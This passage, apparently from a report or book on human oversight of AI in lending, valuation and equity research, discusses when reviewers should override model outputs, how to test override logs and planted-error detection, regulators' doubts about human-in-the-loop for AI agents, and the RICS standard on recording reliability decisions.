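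However, *Second Opinions* also suggests that reviewers raised some rates out of caution. A reviewer who adds a point to every doubtful loan will catch some bad borrowers but overcharge many good ones. The study shows that the changes contained information, but not that they were the right size or made the loans more profitable.

Woo and colleagues believe that the reviewers gained their advantage by interpreting the same information differently. At the Chinese lender, however, rechecking the AI's data was associated with worse results, possibly because LendingClub's algorithm missed more that a careful reader could find than a system with 20,000 variables does. A firm with a simple scorecard may therefore benefit from a second reading of the file, but it should test whether this holds for a stronger model before assuming so.

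### When conditions change for everyone

A model can also lack information about the whole economy. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared automated and human decisions on US car loans before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Some lenders were much more likely to automate applications just above a certain credit score than just below it, so similar borrowers faced different underwriting. Before the pandemic, the two groups of loans performed about equally well. After it began, defaults on the automated loans rose relative to the others.

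Human underwriters responded to the crisis by lending less against each car and for shorter periods. They could also allow for expected lay-offs and for credit scores inflated by payment holidays. The comparison covers borrowers near particular credit scores, most of them fairly creditworthy. Khoei found a similar pattern when comparing fully automated lenders with lenders that used both automated and human underwriting. In that comparison, the damage was greatest among riskier borrowers.

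Lenders moved only a modest share of applications to human underwriters during the pandemic because they had too few staff. A lender can respond faster by changing its policy for all applications, for example by lowering the maximum loan until it has updated the model. The owner of the credit policy should make that change. If each officer adjusts for the economy separately, similar borrowers will get different decisions, and some officers may adjust for a recession that the policy already reflects.

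### Following a discriminatory AI

Regulators often rely on human overseers to stop an AI from treating people unfairly. The European Commission's research centre tested this approach with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked each professional to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken an arithmetic test and decided how much of a small loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how the applicants they chose had performed.

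A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, favouring men and Germans. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. They chose the AI's preferred applicant only about 55% of the time, even when that applicant had a clearly better grade, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. The recommendations still affected whom they chose. Without AI, participants favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians.

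The participants' own preferences also affected their choices, about as much with AI as without it. As a result, the professionals discarded much of the AI's accuracy without removing its bias. The stakes were small and the loans artificial, so the size of these effects may differ in a bank. But a loan officer would also have difficulty correcting a model's bias, because discrimination is a pattern across many decisions and a single file may look reasonable. The firm has to look for it across all the model's results and its officers' overrides.

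*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) recommends giving decision-makers better guidance on when to override the AI, which participants had asked for in follow-up interviews, and data on their own performance. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person to the process doesn't by itself ensure better outcomes.

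### A rule for overriding

The lending studies suggest that a firm could tell its reviewers to override an output only if they have a specific fact about the case that the model lacked, that a colleague could check, and that is important enough to change the result. A signed guarantee from a relative could meet this test, unlike "strong character". A high level of debt would not count if the model already uses it, because the reviewer would be counting it twice.

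The importance of a fact depends on how far the model's estimate is from the point where the decision changes. In the earlier invented example, a lender broke even on £10,000 loans at a default probability of 5.6%. To see what it takes to cross that line, the lender can convert a probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), and use Bayes' rule:

new odds of default = model's odds × (share of defaulters with the fact / share of repayers with the fact)

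Both shares refer to borrowers whom the model rates the same. At 12% the odds are 0.136, and at the break-even point they are 0.059. To justify approving a borrower at 12%, the fact must therefore be at least 0.136 / 0.059, or about 2.3 times, as common among borrowers who repay as among those who default. The same calculation for other borrowers gives:

| Model's default probability | Decision from the score | Fact needed to reverse it |
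|---|---|---|
| 1% | Approve | 5.8 times as common among defaulters |
| 4% | Approve | 1.4 times as common among defaulters |
| 6% | Refuse | 1.1 times as common among repayers |
| 12% | Refuse | 2.3 times as common among repayers |
| 30% | Refuse | 7.3 times as common among repayers |

Suppose that among applicants with a 12% predicted probability of default, 30% of those who repay have a relative's signed guarantee, compared with 10% of those who default. The guarantee is three times as common among repayers, so it lowers the probability of default to about 4.3%, and the officer can approve the loan. A friendly reference that is only 1.5 times as common among repayers would lower it to 8.3%, and the officer should still refuse. Officers will rarely know these ratios exactly, but the table shows that modest evidence can settle a borderline case and that reversing an extreme score takes very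 strong evidence.

Officers should record any fact that might justify overruling the score, and its source, before they see the score. An officer who has already seen an unwelcome refusal can nearly always find something encouraging in the file. If a fact emerges later, such as in a document an applicant produces on appeal, the officer can still use it but should note when it arrived. The firm can then check whether reasons recorded late are less reliable.

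The rule for overruling an output has to apply in both directions. An officer who accepts a new contract as grounds for approving a refused borrower should treat the loss of a similar contract as grounds for refusing an approved one. If officers look for missing facts only among refused applicants, every override adds a loan and none removes one, even if each decision is reasonable. Likewise, an analyst who cuts a revenue forecast by £20 million because a customer has cancelled an order that the model included should raise it by £20 million on news of an equally large order that the model missed.

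A mistake in the model's data, such as a repaid debt still on the borrower's file, needs a correction and a new score, not an override. The officer then doesn't have to guess how much the debt affected the original score.

In the earlier office example, the failing roof meets every part of the rule. The model had no data on the roof, a surveyor can inspect it, and the £300,000 cost of replacing it takes the loan over the lender's limit. The valuer should deduct only that amount from the model's figure. A valuer who also deducts £200,000 because "the market feels soft" has added a second override that no one can check.

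### Testing whether overrides work

A firm can find out whether its overrides help by keeping a log. Each entry needs the model's output and version, the reviewer's decision, the fact that prompted it, the source and date of that fact, and, once it is known, the outcome. The service in Costello and colleagues' experiment did not save the slider's settings, so the researchers had to infer them from how much each company lent. A lender without a log would have the same trouble reconstructing its officers' decisions.

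Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers approve 200 loans that the score would refuse, and that the model gives these borrowers an average default probability of 12%. If the officers' information is worthless and the model is right, the lender should expect 24 defaults, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.12 × 0.88), or about 4.6. If only 15 borrowers default, that is about two standard deviations fewer than expected. A result that low would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so the officers probably knew something useful.

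The loans may still have been a mistake, because 15 defaults in 200 is 7.5%, above the break-even rate of 5.6%. If each loan earns £250 before defaults and each default costs £4,500, the 200 loans earn £50,000 and lose £67,500. The officers picked better borrowers than the score implied, but the lender would have made money only if 11 or fewer had defaulted, or if it had charged these borrowers more.

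Testing individual officers is harder because each one makes fewer overrides. The results for judges suggest that a few people may be much better at overriding than the rest, and a lender would want to give those people more freedom. If ten officers each made 20 of the overrides, a typical officer would average only 2.4 defaults. An officer with no special insight would have about an 8% chance of seeing none. Even if all ten lacked special insight, there would be about a 55% chance that at least one of them saw no defaults, so the lender should wait for many more cases before deciding that it has found an expert.

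Valuations and forecasts are easier to test because the outcome doesn't depend on whether the reviewer agreed with the model. Suppose valuers changed the model's figure for 40 properties that later sold:

| Valuer's change | Properties | Valuer closer to the sale price | Model closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered the figure | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Raised the figure | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| All | 40 | 27 | 13 |

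The total suggests that overrides help, since chance alone would give about 20 out of 40. But all the benefit comes from lowering the figure. These valuers seem to be good at spotting defects, while their increases do no better than chance. The firm could ask for stronger evidence before accepting an increase. It should also compare the average size of the errors, because one large mistake can outweigh several small improvements.

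### The loans nobody sees

When a loan officer refuses an applicant whom the score would approve, the lender never learns whether that applicant would have repaid, so it has no outcome to compare with the model's prediction. An officer who refuses many good borrowers can therefore still have an excellent record on the loans they approve.

The missing outcomes also weaken the test of the 200 approvals, which relies on the model's estimated default rate of 12%. The lender has normally refused such borrowers, so it has little evidence that the estimate is right. In the earlier calibration example, the model predicted a default rate of 10% for the riskiest group, but the actual rate was 7.3%. If it overstated the risk of these 200 borrowers by the same proportion, their true average default rate would be about 8.8%, and the lender should have expected 17 or 18 defaults. In that case, officers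 could easily have matched the actual result of 15 by approving applicants at random.

The most reliable solution is to approve a random sample of the applicants whom the lender would refuse on score alone and see how many default. To distinguish a default rate of 7.5% among the officers' choices from one of 12% in the random sample, the lender would need about 700 loans in each group and would lose about £200,000 on the random group. Making the loans smaller could reduce the cost, but smaller loans might be easier to repay than full-sized ones.

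The courts have the same problem, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to deal with it. A lender that assigns applications to officers at random can simply compare strict officers with lenient ones. Suppose each group receives 5,000 applications. The strict officers approve 3,000 and have 90 defaults, while the lenient ones approve 3,500 and have 150. The 500 extra loans brought 60 extra defaults, a rate of 12%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 6% and 18%, so the extra loans are likely to lose money if the break-even default rate is 5.6%. The comparison assumes that lenient officers approve everyone the strict ones would have approved, which won't be exactly true.

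The lender should at least count the applicants whom the score would have approved but an officer refused. Liu suggests that these missing cases would be a small concern if they made up less than 5% of applications, but a serious one at 20% to 30%. Credit agency records may show whether refused applicants later defaulted on a loan from another lender, although the amount and interest rate may have been different.

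### Putting repeated overrides into the model

If officers keep overriding a score for the same reason, the model may need to account for that reason. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) studied commercial loans that a scorecard had rated and managers had then adjusted, often substantially. Fairly simple machine-learning models could reproduce the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. The managers relied mostly on financial figures and gave less weight to qualitative facts such as the quality of the borrower's management. Some of their changes made up for a scorecard that did not distinguish enough between industries.

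An algorithm that can copy the managers' ratings could also copy their mistakes, so the lender must first check the ratings against actual defaults. Suppose the log shows that officers often approve seasonal businesses whose low winter income reduces their score, and that these borrowers default much less often than predicted. The lender can add seasonality to the model and test the new version on later loans. Officers should then stop overriding for that reason, because the score will already include it.

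## Making sure reviewers are able to disagree

A rule for overriding an output only helps reviewers who can find a reason to use it. They need time, skill, access to the evidence and the authority to act on it, and they need to know that a justified disagreement won't count against them. A firm can put a reviewer's name on every file without providing any of this, so it has to look for other signs that reviewers lack these things.

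### What reviewers need, and how its absence shows

Lack of time is the easiest problem to spot, because reviewers confirm files faster than anyone could read them and override the tool less often on busy days, even though it makes just as many mistakes.

A skilled reviewer knows both the subject and how the tool tends to fail. Reviewers without this knowledge may correct the wording of a valuation memo but not question its growth rate. If a manager asks them what would change their minds about an output, they can't name anything specific.

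When reviewers can't access the evidence, the reasons they record only repeat what was on the screen, such as "score too low". They may ask for a lease or bank statement but receive it after the decision is due.

Reviewers lack authority if someone else routinely reverses their decisions. If loan officers proposed 40 overrides last quarter and the head of lending refused 36, the head of lending is making those decisions. US regulators expect the people who challenge a model to have enough standing to get faults fixed, and reviewers of individual cases need the same standing.

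Penalties for disagreeing are the hardest problem to detect, because reviewers who fear them leave no record of their disagreement. One sign is that reviewers express doubts in conversation but leave them out of the file. Another is that a whole team makes fewer overrides after a manager blames one member for a bad one.

Suppose wrongly overriding an output brings a loan officer four times as much trouble as wrongly accepting one. An officer who wants to avoid trouble will override only when at least 80% sure that the output is wrong, because at 80% the expected trouble is the same either way (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). If both mistakes cost the lender the same, it would want the officer to override whenever they are more than 50% sure.

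The lender can narrow this gap by judging an override on what the officer knew at the time. An officer who approved a borrower because of a verified family guarantee may have made a sound decision even if the borrower later defaulted. Managers should also question officers as closely about the bad outputs they accepted as about the overrides that went wrong.

### Four minutes a file

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loan officer has to review 120 files in an eight-hour day. Even with no breaks or interruptions, that leaves four minutes a file. Tracing a single input to its source took five minutes in the earlier office example, so this officer can't check even one input in each file.

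Disagreeing with outputs makes the shortage of time worse. If each override takes an extra 12 minutes to write up, five overrides take an hour, which leaves the officer three and a half minutes for each file. The officer can recover that hour only by working late or by agreeing with more outputs.

The lender could instead start from the time a proper review takes. At 15 minutes a file, one officer can review 32 files a day, so 120 files a day would need almost four officers. If the lender won't pay for four, it could openly automate the 90 clearest cases, which would leave one officer 16 minutes for each of the other 30.

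### Richer reports and worse forecasts

The best evidence on workload in finance comes from share analysts. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied what happened after the data supplier FactSet launched Mercury on 14 December 2023. Mercury is an LLM tool that answers questions from FactSet's databases and builds charts and presentations. Existing subscribers got it at no extra cost, so many analysts gained access on a known date without seeking it out.

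The researchers collected 46,853 report-company pairs from January 2022 to October 2024, counting a report on three companies as three pairs. The reports came from 413 teams of analysts at 21 brokers. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in reports that cited FactSet with the change in reports that didn't. They also allowed for lasting differences between analysts, and for events affecting a particular company or broker in a given year.

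After the launch, reports citing FactSet became richer relative to the others, with 26% more distinct sources, 24% more topics and 21% more analytical methods. Analysts were also more likely to publish them within three days of a company's earnings announcement.

But the earnings forecasts in these reports became less accurate relative to those of other analysts covering the same company. The decline was 0.157 standard deviations of those analysts' errors. If the errors had a standard deviation of 10 cents a share, for example, a forecast would lose about 1.6 cents of relative accuracy. The reports also generated 21% less abnormal trading, which suggests that investors found them less useful.

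The loss of accuracy was concentrated among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for two or more companies on the same day. It was weak or absent among analysts with lighter workloads. The richer reports also contained more conflicting signals about earnings, and reports with more conflict tended to have less accurate forecasts. An analyst with three forecasts to revise by the evening may not have time to work out whether strong orders matter more than a falling profit margin.

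### Was attention the cause?

The reports might also have become less accurate because the AI gave analysts worse information. To test this, Xue and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to forecast the same earnings. They gave it 66 inputs that an analyst could have had: 48 measures of the signals in the report, 16 facts about the company (such as its sales and debt), and the mean and median of other analysts' recent forecasts.

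The researchers trained the random forest on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. They kept all reports on a company's results for a given year in the same group, so that the model couldn't learn the answer from one report and reuse it for another. They repeated this 100 times with different random splits.

On average, the random forest was slightly more accurate than the analysts. Its accuracy did not detectably fall for FactSet reports after the launch, even in the heavy-workload groups where the analysts' accuracy fell. The researchers conclude that the information was still good and that busy analysts lacked the attention to process it.

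The benchmark is suggestive but not decisive. Much of the random forest's accuracy could have come from the company's past figures and other analysts' forecasts, which didn't depend on the report in question, so the model might have stayed accurate even if the new material in the reports was poor. A separate test partly answers this objection, because the signals in the reports predicted later changes in earnings about as well as before. The random forest may also have had look-ahead bias, since the random splits let it train on years later than those it was forecasting.

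Neither padding by AI nor haste to publish seems to explain the loss of accuracy. The reports did not become more repetitive or harder to read, and the loss was no greater in reports that came out soon after an announcement.

A more basic limit is that the researchers never observed who used Mercury. They inferred its use from citations to FactSet, which analysts also use as an ordinary data service, and some of the comparison reports may have drawn on ChatGPT. Both problems would tend to understate any effect. But analysts chose whether to use FactSet, and the share of reports citing it rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so later users may have differed from earlier ones. An industry-wide trend is unlikely to explain the results, because reports citing other data suppliers, such as Bloomberg, showed no similar changes.

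These analysts used AI to gather information and did not review finished AI forecasts. A reviewer is likely to face a similar problem, because an agent can add sources to a memo much faster than anyone can check them. The average FactSet report went from 19 sources to 24. At five minutes each, checking the extra five would take 25 minutes.

Other research, including a study by Bertomeu and colleagues of Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT, has found that AI improves analysts' accuracy. Xue and colleagues suggest that a general chatbot mainly saves analysts time on routine tasks, while Mercury gave them more to read. They advise firms to limit how many companies an analyst has to update at once, strengthen review when sources conflict, and choose tools that rank and reconcile evidence over tools that return more of it.

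### Twelve false assumptions

Oversight can also fail for reasons other than workload. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve flawed assumptions in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). The table gives an example of how each one could fail in a finance firm.

| Assumption | How it could fail in finance |
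|---|---|
| The system will operate within known conditions | A lender uses a property model built in a rising market to value homes in a falling one |
| The system will pass unusual cases to a person | A credit model scores a borrower with a very unusual income and gives no warning |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | A valuer anchors on the model's figure |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises the system | A loan officer clicks to confirm all 380 refusals |
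| The reviewer has the authority to decide | A manager has to approve every override and rarely does |
| People and machines work better together | Loan specialists make a more accurate model's results worse |
| The reviewer has a suitable way to override | The valuation screen has no field for a different figure |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Sensible-sounding reasons make a wrong score more convincing |
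| Oversight can make up for the system's shortcomings | No single loan file reveals that a model disadvantages women |
| The reviewer knows what to do | The instructions say "review the output" but not what to check |
| The reviewer is able to do the task | The officer has four minutes a file |
| The reviewer has fitting intentions | An underwriter's bonus depends on the number of loans approved |

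Several of these failures can occur together. An override button fixes the seventh failure, but the officer may still not have time to find a reason to use it.

The EDPS considers oversight meaningful only if a person's involvement improves the quality of decisions. This test is harder to meet than whether the reviewer could have changed the outcome, and a firm has to measure results to know whether it passes. The EDPS paper doesn't interpret the law, but its test is a useful standard for a lender's own reviews.

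The EDPS also cites Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone". The human operator nearest an automated system takes the blame for its failures, which protects the system's reputation much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. The officer with 120 files is in this position. When a loan goes bad, the file will show that the officer approved it, but not that the officer had only four minutes to decide. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time and training, and not using them as a fallback when the system fails.

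### Officials' doubts about a person in the loop

Many firms promise to keep a "human in the loop", which usually means a person approves each output before it takes effect. In February, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that people in the industry had told the Bank of England this approach was under strain. According to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026), executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) were also expressing doubts by May, and suggested that keeping overall accountability mattered more.

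Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed AI agents that trade or make payments in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026. She said that relying on a person in the loop for all of an agent's actions "is unlikely to be realistic", and that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind. She added that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly.

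The FSB, which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, reached a similar view in a consultation report published the same month. It said it would be impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time once firms use agents widely. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make an error in any of them.

If an agent takes 300 steps and has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each one, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999<sup>300</sup>, or about 26%, assuming the mistakes are independent. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each step would need two and a half hours, probably longer than the job would have taken by hand.

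Officials propose several alternatives. Breeden called for work on better governance and accountability frameworks, and asked whether markets need the equivalent of circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a collapse. The FSB proposes that a firm's board set boundaries in advance, which could include a ban on fully automated decisions in critical areas. The firm would also define who is responsible for what and make testing independent of development. The FSB suggests that monitoring an AI agent may sometimes require another AI.

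The FSB does not reject human review. According to the law firm Freshfields, its consultation report identifies six forms of oversight, ranging from a person approving every decision, through people handling only the exceptions, to high-level command of the whole system. The report also describes firms that give each AI agent its own identifier and restrict its contact with outside systems unless a person approves.

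In July the Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, replied to the consultation and expressed appreciation for the FSB's leadership (GFMA, 2026). In October, The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported a call for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

These doubts are well founded for agents that act quickly and often, but much weaker for a company valuation or a large loan, where a reviewer can spend hours on one conclusion. The alternatives also depend on people who are able to disagree, because someone has to decide whether a trading agent is behaving badly enough to be stopped. That person faces the same problems of time, evidence and blame as a loan officer.

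Triggers are the most useful of these ideas for everyday lending. The lender with 120 files a day could require a review when the loan is within five percentage points of the loan-to-value limit, when the agent can't find a source document, or when its valuation differs from the AVM's by more than 10%. If these triggers picked out 25 files and the lender added five others at random, the officer would have 16 minutes for each. The random files matter because an agent can make mistakes that set off no trigger. The lender also shouldn't rely on the agent's stated confidence, since LLMs are often overconfident.

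### Measuring time and overrides

A firm that has people review AI outputs should check that the review is more than a formality. The simplest measure is the time each case takes, which most systems already record, but the average alone can mislead. Suppose two officers each review 120 files in 480 minutes. One spends four minutes on every file. The other spends a minute and a half on each of 110 routine files and about half an hour on each of the ten most doubtful. Both average four minutes, but the second officer at least had time to investigate the doubtful files. The firm should therefore look at the spread of times and at which files took longest, allowing for the fact that recorded times include any period when a file was open but the reviewer was away.

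The second common measure is the override rate, the share of outputs that a reviewer changes. On its own it proves little, as this invented example of four loan officers with 500 files each shows:

| Officer | Wrong outputs received | Override rate | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 5% | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 25 | 5% | 1 | 24 | 48 |
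| C | 5 | 1% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 25 | 1% | 5 | 0 | 20 |

Officers A and B have the same override rate, but A removed most of the mistakes and B almost doubled them. Officers C and D also have the same rate as each other, but C received few wrong outputs and corrected them all, while D missed 20. A manager who saw only the override rates might praise A and B for their independence and tell C to be more critical.

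A target for the override rate would make matters worse, because an officer who needs three more overrides by Friday can override three borderline files without having found anything wrong.

Differences in override rates between officers are more informative than the overall rate, provided the system assigns files to officers at random. If officers override 5% of outputs on average and each reviews 300 files, an individual's rate will usually fall between about 2.5% and 7.5% by chance alone. A rate of 15% is a reason to read that officer's files, though the officer could be either careless or unusually observant.

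Comparing override rates at different times of day can reveal fatigue. Suppose that over a month, officers override 36 of the 600 files they review in the first two hours of the day, but only 12 of the 600 they review in the last two. If the files arrive in random order, the difference is too large to be chance, and the officers are probably checking less as they tire. Hirshleifer and colleagues (2019), whom Xue and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern among share analysts, whose forecasts became less accurate as they issued more of them on the same day.

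The firm may have to wait years for the outcomes that show whether overrides were right. It can plant errors in the AI outputs its reviewers check to learn sooner whether they notice them.

### Planting errors

In a planted-error test, the firm deliberately adds errors to some outputs, mixes them with ordinary work and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners the same way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

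Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lender's reviewers handle 2,400 files in a month. The lender plants errors in 40, and the reviewers find 26, a detection rate of 65%. With only 40 errors, chance could have moved that figure a good deal. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range for the true rate, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96:

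(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If reviewers catch 65% of 40 planted errors (*p* = 0.65, *n* = 40), the range for their true catch rate is roughly 50% to 78%. The lender can be fairly sure that its reviewers miss more than a fifth of such errors, but it can't tell whether they miss a quarter or nearly half. Narrowing the range to about five points either side would take around 350 planted errors.

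The results for individuals are much less certain. If ten reviewers each received four of the 40 errors, one who found all four could still have a true detection rate as low as about 51%. The lender should use the test to judge its review process, and wait for many more cases before ranking individual reviewers.

The types of error that reviewers missed may be more useful than the total:

| Planted error | Planted | Found |
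|---|---|---|
| Figure that differs from the source document | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong unit or date | 10 | 8 |
| Important fact left out | 10 | 5 |
| Implausible assumption | 10 | 4 |

The reviewers found 17 of the 20 errors that they could catch by comparing a figure with a document, but only 9 of the 20 that required them to notice an omission or question an assumption. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. More training in checking figures would help this team little. It might help more if reviewers listed what should affect each value before opening the file.

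The lender can also use the test to estimate how many genuine errors got through. Suppose the same reviewers found 13 genuine errors that month. If they catch 65% of errors, there were probably about 20 (13 / 0.65), so they missed about seven. With the range of 50% to 78%, the estimate is between four and 13 missed errors. This assumes that the planted errors were as hard to find as the genuine ones, so the lender should model them on mistakes the tool has made before.

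A reviewer who questioned every output would find every planted error, so the lender has to count false alarms too. If the reviewers also questioned 47 outputs that turned out to be right, only 13 of their 60 queries about ordinary files, or 22%, found an error. That rate can still be worthwhile. If each query takes 20 minutes to settle, the lender spends 20 hours a month finding 13 errors, or about an hour and a half per error, and a single error could cost far more than that staff time. Reviewers would learn to stop raising queries if a manager criticised every mistaken one.

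Planted errors must not harm anyone, so the system should hold each altered file and restore the correct output before any decision reaches a borrower or client. Reviewers should know that the firm runs such tests, but not which files are altered. Reviewers who discover a secret test after missing an error may trust their managers less and report fewer doubts.

The planted errors also need to be rare. In a simulated baggage-screening task, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when 1% did (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*). A training session in which half the files are wrong would therefore make reviewers look more alert than they are in their normal work. In the lender's test, the planted errors made up 1.7% of the month's files, which is much closer to the rate they would normally see.

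### Keeping the skill to disagree

A reviewer who has the time and authority to disagree with a tool can still lose the ability to spot errors after years of relying on it. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations carried out without AI, doctors found at least one growth of the relevant type 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced AI, and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

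The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a faster, more visual task than valuing a company. Comparable evidence from finance is scarce, but the risk is plausible, particularly for junior staff. An analyst who has never built a forecast from a set of accounts may not recognise an implausible growth rate in an agent's spreadsheet.

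A firm can check whether reviewers are losing skill by having them complete some cases without the tool and comparing their accuracy from year to year. Small declines will be hard to detect. A valuer who does two such valuations a month completes 24 a year. If the size of the valuer's errors has a standard deviation of seven percentage points, the average error would have to rise by about four points between years before the firm could rule out chance. By pooling the results of ten valuers, the firm could detect a decline across the group of a little over one point.

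Firms don't need separate tests if their reviewers already record an estimate before seeing the tool's output. Those estimates show how well each reviewer judges without the tool, and making them gives the reviewer regular practice.

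## Recording the judgement and reporting it to others

A client or credit committee usually sees only the finished memo, so they can't tell whether the reviewer spent an hour checking an AI output or copied it. The file should show what the reviewer did, and the memo should tell readers enough to judge how far to rely on the conclusion. Surveyors have the most detailed rules on both. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out the RICS standard on AI, which took effect worldwide on 9 March 2026. RICS takes its standards into account in disciplinary cases and expects judges will probably do the same.

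### When the RICS standard applies

The standard covers AI outputs that have a "material impact" on a surveying service. The firm asks whether the output could influence the service and, if so, how. An AI summary of a lease has a material impact if the surveyor relies on it when writing a report. So does an AI recommendation about where in a building to look for a fault. A tool that only schedules site visits probably has no material impact.

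A firm must record its finding and the reasons for it only when it finds a material impact. If it wrongly treats a lease summary as incidental, it may therefore have nothing on file for anyone to question. A one-line note of the decision would fix this.

Some of the required records cover the whole firm. Before using a tool with a material impact, the firm must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate way to do the task. It must keep a register of such tools, with each one's purpose, date of first use and next review date. It must also keep a register of risks, such as bias and wrong outputs, and staff must update this register at least quarterly. If a supplier won't answer questions about its training data, for example, the firm must record the missing information as a risk. Because the firm keeps these records centrally, the file for each job can be short.

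### The written reliability decision

For each output with a material impact, the surveyor must decide in writing whether it is reliable enough to use. The surveyor must list any relevant assumptions and the main concerns about reliability, including any about the underlying data. For each concern, the surveyor must give the reason and consider whether anything could lessen it. The surveyor must then state the overall effect on reliability and whether the output is reasonable to use for its intended purpose.

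A qualified surveyor, named in the record, must prepare this decision or supervise whoever does, and must accept responsibility for the use of the output. If the surveyor concludes that the output isn't fit for purpose, the firm must tell the client in writing and explain why. Read literally, this requirement applies even if the surveyor discards the output and does the work by hand.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender asks a surveyor to value a house for a £280,000 mortgage. The lender's limit is 75% of the value. A valuation model puts the house at £400,000, which would make the loan 70% of the value. The surveyor then finds that the model's floor area includes a loft room without building-regulations approval. A short record could look like this:

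| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | House-price model, version 4.1, run on 5 November 2026: £400,000 |
| Material impact | Yes, because I use the figure in reaching my valuation |
| My estimate before seeing the output | £365,000, recorded on 4 November after I inspected the house |
| Assumptions | Average condition and 100 square metres of living space |
| Concern about floor area | The 100 square metres include a 10-square-metre loft room without approval. I removed it and ran the model again, which gave £372,000 |
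| Concern about recent prices | Only four houses nearby have sold since June, so the model may miss a change in the market. I compared the house with three of them, which lessens the concern but doesn't remove it |
| Reliability | The original figure is too high to use. The corrected figure is reasonable as one input to my valuation |
| Conclusion | £370,000 |
| Responsible surveyor | Jane Pryce MRICS. I accept responsibility for the use of this output |

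The standard's list of what to record for a reliability decision doesn't include the model version, the surveyor's first estimate or the final valuation. These are worth adding because the firm can use them later to measure how far its surveyors move their estimates towards the model's, and whether that helps.

### Random samples for high volumes

A lender might want new values for 2,000 homes a month to update its loan book. RICS accepts that in such cases the valuation firm generally does not need to write a decision on every output. The firm is still accountable for every output and must check random samples at regular intervals.

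The standard sets no sample size. If 3% of the valuations contain a serious error, a random sample of 20 has about a 46% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 about 84%. Even if all 60 are sound, as many as 5% of the valuations, or 100 homes, could be wrong. The firm should therefore record how many outputs it checked, how it chose them and what it found, since a client can't judge the likely error rate from "we sample regularly".

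### Telling the client before the work starts

Before using AI with a material impact, firms must tell clients in writing when they will use it and for what purpose. The terms of engagement must identify which parts of the work will involve AI and explain how the client can contest its use, seek redress or, if possible, opt out. They must also describe the firm's professional indemnity cover for AI, if that information is available. To upload confidential data to an AI system, a firm needs written consent from the people affected and must take reasonable steps to check that the risk is acceptable.

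If a client asks for more information, the firm must be able to describe in writing the type of system, its limitations, the checks the firm made before using it and the firm's decisions about the output's reliability. A surveyor should therefore write each record assuming that the client may read it.

### American and Australian guidance for accountants

Accountants who value businesses have less binding guidance. The AICPA published its *Guidelines for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Forensic and Valuation* (2025) on 1 October 2025 and describes them as "neither authoritative guidance nor standards", though its code of conduct still applies to members who use AI. Only members can download the guidelines, so a client can't easily check an accountant's work against them. CCAB's *statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026),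 a consultation draft from the UK's accountancy bodies, also reminds accountants of their existing duties.

Australia's Accounting Professional & Ethical Standards Board (APESB) is preparing guidance on AI in valuation and forensic accounting. The agenda for its 4 September meeting included a preliminary draft by the board's staff, who state in it that the text has no authority of its own (APESB, 2026). The draft explains how APESB's binding standards apply to AI, including a rule that valuers must keep working papers showing the basis of their calculations.

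APESB's draft distinguishes AI that supports an accountant's own process, such as summarising documents, from AI that affects the substance of an opinion, such as finding comparable sales. Under the draft, accountants should check and disclose more as the AI contributes more to the substance. RICS, by contrast, counts even a document summary as material if the surveyor relies on it in a report.

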